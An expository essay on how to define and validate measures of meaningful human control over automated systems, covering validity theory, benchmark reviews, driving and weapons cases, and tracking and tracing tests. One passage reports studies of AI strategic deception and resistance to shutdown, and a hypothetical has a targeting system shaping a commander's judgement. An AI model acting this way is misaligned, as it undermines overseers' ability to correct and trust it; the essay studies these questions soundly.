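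Another is to set a *minimum level* for each component and pass only systems that reach all of them. This suits Article 36 and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who rule out trade-offs between components. But the agency now needs five thresholds, and a system that narrowly misses one fails just like a system that misses them all.

A *partial ranking* places one system above another only if the first is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. This requires an order within each component but no common unit, and it leaves many pairs unranked. If five components varied independently and without ties, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems was better on all five would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in 16. The true share of pairs that can be ranked is probably higher, since an agency that trains its staff well may also give them time and authority.

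People who disagree about weights can sometimes extend the ranking. If they all think responsiveness deserves between 30% and 60% of the weight, South ranks higher across that range, with or without the square root. This seems the most promising approach for comparing designs, while minimum levels suit an inspector who must pass or fail a design. Measures of economic inequality also have to meet competing demands, and LSE's *Measurement requires compromises* (2026) reports that Alessandra Basso and Alexandrova call for case-by-case compromises.

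None of this shows where control becomes "meaningful". If ten seconds with a file is too little and half an hour is plenty, no observation will identify the second at which the time becomes sufficient. Some thresholds are still better than others. If caseworkers missed nearly all planted errors when they had less than two minutes, a one-minute rule would be hard to defend. Beyond such evidence, the threshold depends on what is at stake for the people affected. An agency can give reasons for a threshold chosen this way, and can revise it when the reasons change.

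How sure an inspector must be that a system falls below the line is a separate question. Alexandrova describes Richard Rudner and Heather Douglas's argument that the evidence required should depend on the consequences of error. On this view, fairly little evidence is enough to accept that a drug causes heart attacks. By the same reasoning, an inspector should need less evidence to fail a weapon than to fail software that issues parking fines.

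### The manipulated commander

In a hypothetical case, a commander has worked for a year with an automated targeting system that chooses which surveillance reports she sees and puts the ones it rates most threatening at the top. Over the year, she has come to believe that a car that stops twice near a checkpoint is probably hostile. She orders strikes on such cars, and the system carries out her orders exactly. If she had judged otherwise, it would not have fired. She knows the weapon's range and error rate, can call off any strike, and accepts that she must answer for the results.

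She would score well on all five components and comfortably pass on a weighted total. But the system helped produce the reasons it now follows, so it is doubtful that she is really directing it.

Instructors, staff officers and maps influence every commander, so an objection to the machine's influence on her has to be that it was the wrong kind, which is a value judgement. A measure could make that judgement explicit, for instance by counting only reasons she acquired in a way she could have examined and rejected. Competent people will contest this. Some will say control means command, so it doesn't matter where her beliefs came from. Others will reply, with Fischer and Ravizza, that her way of deciding must be her own. The tracing condition arguably supports this second view, if the effects she must understand include the system's effects on her own judgement. An operationalist who defined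 control as the system's responsiveness to her orders could not take part in this dispute. Minimum levels would help only if one of them covered the problem, for example by requiring her to know what kinds of report the system leaves out.

An experiment could settle part of the question. An army could randomly assign officers to spend six months with either the ranked reports or the same reports in order of arrival, then give everyone the same 50 recorded incidents to judge. If the two groups judged differently, that would show that the ranking shapes judgement, but not that it manipulates anyone. If the officers who had used the ranking were better at telling hostile cars from harmless ones, it might just have trained them well.

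Consulting the commander would not settle the rest. The system has also shaped her view of what a commander needs to know, so she might well prefer a test that she passes. Alexandrova and Fabian's method gives people in other roles an equal say. That offers some protection, provided some of those people have not spent the year reading the same reports.

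## How to tell whether a measure is valid

The manipulated commander would score well on all five components of control. Either she has control or the tests miss part of it, and we can't tell which from her scores. Psychologists had the same problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence. They ask how *valid* a measure is, meaning how well the evidence supports interpreting its scores as a measure of the intended construct.

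### From predicting an outcome to measuring a construct

The simplest way to validate a test is to compare it with a *criterion*, an independent measure of what the tester wants to know. An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks can check later whether the high scorers became good workers. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked what psychologists should do when no available criterion is good enough.

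"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. But if a psychologist says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Further studies then find that the test correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition should correlate with career aims, so anxiety is the better explanation.

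Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations around a construct its *nomological network*. A small network for human control in a benefits office might include the expectations that caseworkers with more time have more control, that those with more control let fewer of the software's mistakes through, and that typing speed is unrelated to control. A measure gains support when its scores fit the network. When they don't fit, the problem may be the measure, whatever the researchers compared it with, or their theory of control.

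People also have to accept roughly the same network. Cronbach and Meehl write that someone who rejects the author's theory "cannot accept the author's validation". A study may therefore convince people who equate control with oversight but not people who equate it with responsiveness to the law.

Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score rather than the test itself. For example, a computer log is strong evidence that a caseworker opened a file but weak evidence that she thought about it. Messick also argued that the use of a score and the consequences of that use need justifying. His matrix separated interpretation from use and evidence from consequences. Shepard (2016) considers the matrix a mistake because it encouraged people to treat connected issues as separate, but agrees that researchers should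 validate a test for particular uses.

Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's procedure, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Seven kinds of evidence

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) sorts the evidence for validity into seven kinds. Its examples come from software that scores people, but the same kinds of evidence apply to measures of human control.

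| Kind of validity | A question about a measure of human control |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible to people who know the work? |
| Content | Does the measure cover every part of the chosen definition of control, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of control that researchers have already validated? |
| Discriminant | Does it mostly reflect something else, such as how experienced the caseworkers are? |
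| Predictive | Do fewer of the software's mistakes reach applicants where scores are high? |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what people have good reason to believe, for instance that impossible quotas reduce control? |
| Consequential | What happens to caseworkers and applicants when somebody acts on the scores? |

Face validity is the weakest of these. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) points out that plausible scores don't show that a measure is valid, though implausible ones count against it. It also mentions tests of social intelligence, which may look sensible but lack discriminant validity because they correlate too highly with tests of mental alertness.

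COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, has a problem with content because it defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and doesn't allow for false arrests. Comparing COMPAS with similar software would not reveal this problem. Jacobs and Wallach expect its scores to agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, and warn that such agreement gives a false sense of security.

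Human judgement can be an equally poor standard. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) examines the use of language models to grade text. Researchers have justified this mainly by showing that the models' grades correlate with people's, but those people often worked from vague instructions. The models' instructions were no better. When three teams had models grade the fluency of summaries from one well-known collection, one team gave no definition of fluency and another made up its own.

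Discriminant evidence can uncover a fault that nobody was looking for. American hospitals picked patients for extra care with software that used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a proxy for need. Only 18% of the patients that one such model picked were Black. Investigators found that costs differed greatly between Black and white patients with similar needs, so the software was partly measuring access to care.

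Predictive evidence is harder to interpret for control than for health. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, holds that effective oversight reduces risk. If so, a valid measure of oversight should predict lower risk. But an office with excellent software will make few mistakes even if nobody checks the software's output, so researchers have to compare offices whose software is about equally good. People can also be fully in control and still decide badly, like the commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack. A score's failure to predict good outcomes is therefore evidence against its validity only if the chosen definition implies that control leads to good outcomes.

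### Two ways for a score to go wrong

Messick reduced the threats to validity to two, and thought that every assessment suffers from both to some degree.

*Construct underrepresentation* means that a measure leaves out part of the construct. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, uses a single question about perceived control to represent the subjective side of meaningful human control, and acknowledges that single questions cannot fully capture broad constructs. The driving study described earlier, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, asked drivers one question about whether they had sufficient control and one about whether they felt responsible. The researchers wanted a questionnaire short enough to repeat after every trial, and they present it only as an example of how to measure some aspects of control. This compromise is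 reasonable as long as readers don't treat the answers as a measure of control as a whole.

*Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something other than the construct affects the score. It can make scores too low, as when a history test is so wordy that poor readers fail it. Similarly, a blind caseworker who studies every file would score zero for oversight if her screen reader fetched the files by a route the log doesn't record. Construct-irrelevant variance can also make scores too high. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can boost people's scores through superficial fluency or length. If an office rated its caseworkers' control by the quality of their written reasons, software that drafted the reasons would raise the rating without anyone thinking harder.

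Messick counted a consequence against validity only if one of the two faults caused it. If managers discipline the blind caseworker over her score, the harm comes from a faulty measurement. If a minister reads an accurate low score and abolishes the caseworkers in response, that may be terrible policy, but it doesn't make the measure less valid. Jacobs and Wallach say instead that nobody should use measurements where doing so would compromise values worth upholding. Both positions seem right, but Messick's is about whether a measure is accurate, and Jacobs and Wallach's is about whether to use it. The minister's reaction is a reason to keep the score from him, even though the score is accurate.

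Correlations can sometimes put bounds on how much of the variation in a score reflects the intended concept. The square of the correlation between two measures is the share of variation they have in common. Cronbach and Meehl considered a test of creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge, that correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic. At least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 0.60², or 36%. The true share would lie between 36% and 84%. By the same reasoning, if an oversight score correlated 0.50 with typing speed, a quarter of the variation between caseworkers would be irrelevant to their control.

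### Repeatable but wrong

*Reliability* is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when the thing it measures has not changed. Random errors reduce a measure's reliability, and systematic errors reduce its validity. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. He is unlikely to have improved that much, so the model was probably unreliable.

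The oversight score from the benefits offices has the opposite problem. It is consistent, but it doesn't show that anybody read the files. An auditor who rechecks the same 200 cases from North will find the same 60 opened files. A fresh sample of 200 would typically give a score between about 24% and 36%, so the gap between North's 30% and South's 90% would remain.

Agreement between raters doesn't show that a measure is valid either. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that raters can agree perfectly about a distorted input. He cites a benchmark, or standard test, for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Agents that did nothing passed 38% of its airline-booking tasks, and would presumably pass them again. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents that Caban examined, 26 gave no measure of agreement that allows for chance. He chose the papers to illustrate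 the main kinds of failure, so the share for the whole field may differ.

An unstable score can reflect a real change in what is being measured rather than a fault in the measure. If a caseworker's score drops on Friday afternoons, when the queue is longest, she may have less control then. A fair retest has to keep her time, information and authority the same.

### Doing without a true value

There is no standard example of human control to check a measure against, the way a standard weight can be used to check a bathroom scale. Cronbach and Meehl thought a science could start from poor judgements and improve on them, and gave temperature as an example. People first judged heat by touch. They noticed that mercury expands when things feel hotter, and then that it gives steadier results than touch does. Samples of one material, for instance, melt at nearly the same thermometer reading, and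 physicists eventually came to trust the thermometer over touch.

Measures of control might improve in this way too, but probably not as far. Temperature appears in exact physical laws, while control is related to other concepts only by rough tendencies. Steadier readings also couldn't settle some disagreements, such as whose reasons should count. Three kinds of check are still available.

The easiest test is to compare *cases that everyone agrees on*. Thurstone and Chave validated a scale of attitudes to the church by showing that church members and people who never went scored differently. A scale that couldn't tell these groups apart would have been hard to defend, even though it wasn't meant to measure churchgoing. A test for control could compare two offices. In one, software refuses applications at random and caseworkers must sign 400 refusals a day without reading the files. In the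 other, caseworkers read each file, apply the law consistently and can overrule the software. Supporters of either reading of control would rank the second office higher. A measure that separates the two has passed a minimal test, though it may still be useless for the offices in between, which are the ones people argue about.

A more demanding check is to take some control away and see whether the score falls. Cronbach and Meehl regarded a retest after a deliberate intervention as more powerful than just testing again later. Researchers could ask caseworkers to decide archived cases, so that no applicant loses money. In a random half of the sessions, they could secretly disconnect the button for rejecting the software's recommendation. The oversight score depends on whether the caseworker opened the evidence and whether office rules let her disagree, so it would stay the same in those sessions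 even though her decisions had no effect. This would show that the score leaves out influence on the outcome. The researchers should also change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the screen, and confirm that the score does not change.

Someone still has to judge that disconnecting the button reduces control. People who equate control with responsiveness to the law may disagree if the software applies the law better than the caseworkers do. But people can usually agree more easily on whether a change increases or reduces control than on how much control there is.

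The remaining check is *agreement between unlike methods*. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), several measures of one construct should share a signal, apart from the errors peculiar to each. A simple model shows why the methods have to differ. Suppose each score is made up of control, *c*, the method of measurement, *m*, and random error, *e*:

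score = *a* × *c* + *b* × *m* + *e*

If all the quantities are standardized, and control, method and errors are unrelated to one another, two scores obtained by the same method correlate at *a*₁*a*₂ + *b*₁*b*₂. Two questionnaires that barely reflect control (*a* = 0.3 for both) but strongly reflect how cheerfully people answer them (*b* = 0.8 for both) would correlate at 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73, which looks like strong agreement. If one of them were replaced by an equally weak measure based on computer logs that cheerfulness didn't affect, the correlation would drop to 0.09.

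Low agreement between different methods doesn't prove that either is bad. The benefits offices changed places in the ranking because the two instruments measured different interpretations of control. Researchers should expect agreement only between measures of the same interpretation.

### How well AI researchers validate their measures

Developers of language model benchmarks also have no true value to compare their results with when they test "reasoning" or "harmlessness". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the review of 445 benchmarks that Branford and Kraft cite. It started from 46,114 articles from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model cut those to 522, and 29 experts chose the final 445 and coded them.

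Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. The benchmark was compared with others for similar abilities in 35.2% of the articles, and with a more realistic setting in 31.2%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers found evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of the articles. This count is generous because it includes cases where the developers only suggested that their design better captured what users want.

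Both of Messick's faults occur in the benchmarks reviewed. Maths questions from an exam that bans calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so scores on them don't predict how well a model handles harder numbers. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, models had to answer in a set format, which can be difficult in itself. A model trained on the questions may also answer them correctly from memory.

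The review's percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review. Still, only a large error would make 16% an acceptable figure. Branford and Kraft add that wider awareness of such faults does not seem to have made benchmarks less important.

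Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) address control more directly in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They say that control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to this, including strategic deception and resistance to being shut down. Because some studies dealt with several properties, there were 25 assessments, each decided by a majority of three of the authors. The grading did not include comparison with a criterion, because no gold standard exists.

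On construct validity, seven of the 25 assessments were rated as reasonable, 15 as calling for caution and three as insufficient. None was rated as reasonable on *external validity*, or whether results carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible", a term they use to describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event.

A test result may have an explanation other than the property the test is meant to measure. A model that recognises a public benchmark may have inferred that it is being tested, or it may only remember the text. Scores on one test of this kind of awareness correlate moderately with scores on a test of general knowledge, which raises the question of what the awareness test measures. In a study of resistance to shutdown, harmful action was the only way for the model to keep its goal, so the model may simply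 have been solving the problem it was given.

The three raters also had access to lists of validity problems written by language models, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared source. Their verdict on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, reverses depending on how strict the grading is. The models in the 19 studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current systems can do, though the criticisms of method don't depend on which model was tested. A more basic limit for this report is that the studies measure what an AI system might do to escape control, not whether the people in charge of it have control.

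### Questions for any measure of control

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that itself needs testing, including for when it happens and how it fails. The questions below likewise test measures of control. If a score stays the same when somebody removes the kind of control it is meant to measure, the measure is invalid, however well it does on the other questions. Leaving out a component is less serious, provided that whoever reports the score says so.

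1. Which definition of control does the measure assume, and what decision will people base on the score?
2. Which of the five components does it cover: knowledge, ability and authority to intervene, influence on the outcome, responsiveness to reasons, an answerable person?
3. What else could raise or lower the score?
4. Does it give the same result when nothing relevant has changed?
5. Does it separate cases that everyone agrees on?
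6. Does the score fall when somebody takes control away, and stay put when they change something irrelevant?
7. Does it agree with a measure of the same definition that works by a different method?
8. Who suffers if the score is wrong?

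## Tracking and tracing turned into tests

Any measure of control needs a definition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer the most precise one. Under their *tracking* condition, a decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances".

Their *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be in a position to understand what the system can do. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may have "legitimate moral reactions toward them" because of the system's effects and the person's own role.

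Most attempts to test for these conditions concern cars. Tracking calls for experiments on the system, and tracing for questions about people.

### Changing one thing at a time

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a soldier's sensor tracks whether children are near a target when it would report them if they were there and would not if they weren't. A system under meaningful human control has to track both the relevant facts and people's reasons in this way.

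Good results don't prove that a system does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies and made no mistakes. Most of the wolf photos had snow in them, and the software was responding to the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. To find such a fault, a tester has to separate things that usually occur together, such as wolves and snow.

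The definition suggests a procedure:

1. Name the people whose reasons the system should respond to.
2. List their reasons and the facts that bear on them.
3. Change one relevant fact or reason, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes in the right way.
4. Change an irrelevant fact and see whether the behaviour stays the same.

Imagine a town with two models of driverless shuttle that pass a school. The council wants them to slow down when children are on the pavement. Testers simulate 50 pairs of trips that differ only in whether children are there, and another 50 pairs that differ only in whether a parked van is white or red. The figures are invented:

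| Change | Shuttle A slows down | Shuttle B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Children appear on the pavement | 45 of 50 (90%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| The white van becomes a red one | 10 of 50 (20%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| Difference | 70 points | 8 points |

Someone who ran only the first test would prefer Shuttle B, even though it hardly distinguishes children from red paint. The difference between the rates shows this, but it gives equal weight to a missed child and a needless slowdown. Few parents would consider these errors equally bad, so the testers should report both rates.

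Suppose the council extends the lower speed to evenings because a youth club has opened in the school. If Shuttle A keeps to its old hours because nobody has updated its software, it responds to the children but not to the council's instructions. Only a test that changes those instructions would show this. The test with fictional benefit applications described earlier had the same gap, since it varied the applicants' savings but never the legal limit on them.

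Testers can observe how fast a shuttle drives, but they have to judge which facts are relevant, what the right response is and how often the shuttle must give it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this frequency needs a reasonable threshold that depends on the purpose. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* likewise treats tracking as a matter of degree.

Changing one fact at a time also misses facts that matter only in combination. A shuttle might respond well to children and to rain, but badly to children in the rain. With ten yes-or-no facts, there are ten single changes from any starting point but 1,024 possible situations. Testers won't cover them all in any realistic setting, so a tracking score depends partly on which situations they chose.

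### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons but doesn't specify whose. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2020) arranges these reasons on a *proximity scale*, by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. A driver's intentions to brake or steer right are at the near end. Her plans, such as getting home, are further away, and the norms and values of society, which governments express through laws, are further still.

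*Distal* (distant) reasons usually come earlier and are more complex than *proximal* (near) ones. A driver may turn right because she intends to leave the motorway, plans to go home, wants to get to bed early and aims to do well at work. Only the order of the reasons matters, so a vehicle on Mars that obeys a steering command after a 14-minute delay is still responding to a proximal reason.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the scale to the fatal Tesla crash of 2016. The car responded well to the driver's proximal intentions, and would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car had no way to detect that letting go of the controls now conflicted with that intention. It could have served that intention by slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane after he ignored its warnings. They conclude that more automation can sometimes increase meaningful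 human control. A measure that only counted how often the driver used the controls would not capture this increase.

They also sketch two rules for a future car. The car responds to a proximal reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distal one, and among the reasons that remain, it responds to the most proximal. In their example, Lucy drives home manually in thick fog. Her car lets her, until it swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen. John comes to the same wreck and tries to drive on. His car locks him out of the controls, pulls over and tells him to help the victims, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

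Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer these rules only as one possible policy, and a reason's distance is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose Lucy has long aimed to save fuel, and she brakes for a dog. Braking wastes fuel, so under the first rule the car should ignore her. If she also has a distal reason not to kill dogs, her two distal reasons conflict, and the rules don't settle which comes first. The scale works better as a checklist that testers can use to include reasons at every distance. As Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say, reasonable people may disagree about which reasons should take priority.

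Pedestrians raise a further problem, because someone who steps onto a zebra crossing makes an automated car stop, perhaps without realising that she is influencing a machine. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* concludes that designers should make sure a system never responds to the reasons of people who lack the knowledge and awareness that tracing requires. Taken literally, this goes too far, since a car should stop for a toddler. It seems better to require that the car respond to the toddler's interests and that somebody else understand the car and answer for it.

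### Actual reasons and good reasons

Testers also need to know whether a system should respond to the reasons people act on or the reasons they ought to act on. Veluwenkamp (2022) gives the example of Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it isn't going to rain, she has a *motivating* reason to take the umbrella but no *normative* one, because nothing actually counts in favour of taking it.

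Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons. The tracking condition comes from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which explains why a drug addict may lack control. The addict acts on powerful motivating reasons but can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. A system that followed only what people happened to want could have the same defect.

This makes testing harder, because researchers can ask people what they want or watch what they do, but somebody has to judge what they have good reason to do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. He has strong normative reasons not to go, yet it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One solution is to design the car to ignore why its passengers want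 to go somewhere. The designers would then have decided in advance that the car should disregard some good reasons, which is itself a moral decision.

Veluwenkamp finds a second difficulty. If tracking is supposed to show who is responsible, the reasons a system tracks have to belong to somebody in particular. But under classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reasons. If avoiding a crash would produce the most happiness, the designer and the operator both have a reason to avoid it, so a car that responds to that reason doesn't show which of them is responsible for the car.

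*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* replies that many reasons belong to people because of their roles. A professor, for example, has reason to make time for her students because she is their supervisor. This helps when one person delegates work to one system, but it helps less with a car, because designers and drivers both have role-based reasons not to hit pedestrians. Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracing alone determine who is responsible. That also seems better for measurement, since tracking and tracing can fail separately and a combined result would hide which one failed.

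Sometimes the reasons don't settle what to do. Kozlovski gives the case of software that recommends which of two patients should receive an organ, where good reasons favour each and neither choice is better. The choices needn't be exactly equal, since a slight improvement in one patient's prospects often wouldn't settle the matter. A test that made such an improvement and expected a different recommendation could therefore fail a good system. Testers should mark the cases in which more than one answer is acceptable before they start.

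### An assistant that gets each decision right

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes an AI agent that handles the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. It drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines requests, dozens of them an hour. It has a good reason for every meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent turns away far more students than journalists or collaborators. The professor would object if she saw the pattern, because she cares about mentoring. The agent has followed her immediate reasons but not this more distant one.

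The test of single changes would miss this. Suppose the agent declines seven of ten requests from students and eight of 40 from everyone else. A tester takes one declined request and changes the sender from a student to a journalist, but keeps the date and the clash the same. The agent declines again, so it seems to treat everyone alike, although the test shows only that it treated these two senders alike in this one decision.

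To detect the failure, the tester has to change the distant reason and observe the agent for longer. She could run the same simulated week twice, once with an instruction that mentoring matters and once without. If the agent declines seven students both times, it isn't tracking the professor's commitment to them.

The paper proposes that people write such commitments into a *normative agenda* before the agent starts. The agenda sets out the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should consider, and when it must hand a decision back. The agent tracks the agenda if its behaviour changes when the agenda changes. Testers can observe this, but not whether the agenda contains everything the professor cares about. She may not know what she cares about until she sees a week's results, so the paper recommends that she repeatedly inspect the results and revise the agenda.

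The example shows that a test of tracking has to cover a period long enough for the relevant reason to matter, which may be two seconds for braking but is more like a term for mentoring. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often real agents go wrong in the way it describes.

### Scoring tracing step by step

The best-known method for tracing is a *cascade* that Calvert and others developed for automated driving. As Calvert describes it, the assessor first identifies the parts of the driving system, including the driver, the vehicle and the surrounding traffic. The assessor then works out how far each person involved can exert meaningful control, and arrives at a score.

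A simplified four-step version, with each step scored from 0 to 5, shows how this can work for the driver in the 2016 Tesla crash. The scores are invented, but the considerations behind them come mostly from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's discussion of the case.

| Step | Consideration | Score | Lowest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could he physically stop the car? | The brakes worked | 5 | 5 |
| Did he understand what the system could not do? | He may have had no proper training for it | 2 | 2 |
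| Could he stay ready to take over? | He may not have known how hard this is | 1 | 1 |
| Did he realise that he was responsible? | The car warned him repeatedly, but its maker called the system "autopilot" | 3 | 1 |

The four scores average 2.75, but under a *weakest-link* rule the result is the lowest score, 1. The running score in the last column also shows where control was lost. The brakes worked, but they were little help because the driver wasn't ready to press them.

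*Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) draws the same lesson from analyses of real crashes. Drivers often had access to the controls but could not use them meaningfully in an emergency, even though the manufacturer and the law expected them to. Drivers need from two to 26 seconds to take over from an automated car, so an assessor can't assume they are ready just because the car has a steering wheel.

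The choice of rule matters most for someone with full knowledge and no authority. An engineer at a car company might know exactly when the sensors fail, accept that people could fairly blame her for a crash, and have the skill to fix the fault, but her managers won't let her delay the release. Suppose she scores 5 each for knowledge, awareness of her responsibility and skill, and 0 for authority. Averaging gives her 3.75, which means she had more control than the driver, while the weakest-link rule gives her 0.

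Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording arguably supports neither result. Their tracing condition mentions only understanding, so the engineer fully meets it if it is read literally. But they also write that tracing ensures that some people are able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes. Calvert's version explicitly adds the ability to act. An assessor who leaves authority out will find control in many organisations where the people who understand the problem can't do anything about it.

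The weakest-link rule can produce scores that are too low when assessors make errors. Suppose a driver truly deserves a 4 at each of four steps, and an assessor's errors are independent and equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1. The chance that at least one score comes out as 3 is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%, so the rule will usually rate this driver too low. Adding more steps makes the problem worse. To reduce this bias, several assessors could score each step separately and then apply the rule to the average score for each step.

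Tracing also needs only one suitable person, so the assessor has to combine scores across people:

tracing score = the highest, among all the people involved, of each person's lowest score

The order of these steps matters. In the earlier example, suppose the programmers score 5 for understanding the weapon and 1 for accepting responsibility, while the commanders score 1 and 5. Each person's lowest score is 1, so the tracing score is 1. An assessor who instead took the highest score anyone achieved on each requirement would get 5 and 5, and would miss the responsibility gap.

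In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the automated driving system was active and the operator had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. Kozlovski lists the people who might have been responsible, including the designers, the software engineers, the operator and the legislators who allowed such cars on public roads. He argues that naming one of them afterwards would satisfy the tracing condition only if that person had suitable training and a practical way to act on the responsibility. Records can show what training someone received and what controls they had, but deciding whether the training was good enough, or whether it would be fair to blame them, takes judgement.

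### Asking Tesla drivers

In 2025, researchers reported interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, two systems that drive the car while a person supervises. They turned tracking and tracing into criteria for assessing what the drivers told them. They concluded that several factors affect how far the systems support meaningful human control in practice.

Interviews suit tracing fairly well. A driver can say what she thinks the car can do and who she thinks would be to blame for a crash. But people often overestimate how well they understand a machine, so researchers could test drivers' understanding by showing them recorded situations and asking what the car would do next.

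Interviews are weaker evidence of tracking. A driver's report that her car brakes for shadows suggests that it responds to irrelevant facts. But she knows only what the car did on her own trips, not what it would have done if one thing had been different. She also can't speak for the cyclists, designers and legislators whose reasons may count as well. A simulator experiment combined with interviews would cover more of the definition than either method alone.

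### Four properties of a system under control

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues instead identified four properties that engineers could build into a system to support both tracking and tracing. Other researchers have since based a questionnaire on these properties.

The first property is an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which it ought to drive. The same distinction applies to a hammer, which can be used as a weapon but ought not to be. The second property is that people and machines have compatible *representations* of the task and of each other's limits. This property is missing if the driver thinks the car is steering while the car's software leaves the steering to the driver.

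The third property is that people have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. The fourth is that explicit links connect the machine's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. With a *forward link*, people who make morally important decisions realise at the time that they are responsible for them. With a *backward link*, investigators can start from an outcome and readily find the human decisions that led to it.

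| Property | What an inspector can observe | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | Whether written limits exist and how often the system leaves them | Whether the limits reflect the right moral reasons |
| Compatible representations | Whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether both sides have the same record of who is in charge | Which facts each side needs to represent |
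| Ability and authority | Users' permissions, the time they have, and their performance in drills | How much ability is enough |
| Links to responsible people | Whether logs lead from an outcome to named decisions | Whether those people grasped what was at stake |

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the properties with software that scores job applicants on their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice in video interviews. The employer sets the pass mark, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores. To test for compatible representations, an inspector could ask the hiring manager what she means by "creativity" and then check whether applicants who fit her description score higher. If the software responds mainly to smiling, its representation of creativity doesn't match hers.

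The third property is the easiest to check without inventing a scale. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that people should be responsible only for tasks they have the authority to perform, and have authority only over tasks they are able to perform. With ⊆ meaning "is contained in", this gives:

tasks she answers for ⊆ tasks she may perform ⊆ tasks she can perform

An inspector can write out the three lists and look for items that break the chain. Suppose the hiring manager has to explain rejections to applicants and company policy allows her to, but she can't because the software gives her no explanation. The inspector can find this fault without assigning any numbers. Longer lists are harder to check because ability comes in degrees. The manager may be able to spot discrimination in ten applications but not in a thousand.

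Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, so a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control. They also write that improving any of the properties leads to more control. These claims are hard to reconcile. If the manager has no authority, better logs make it easier to find out who designed the software, but they don't give her more control over whom the company hires. Under a weakest-link rule, only an improvement in the weakest property raises the score.

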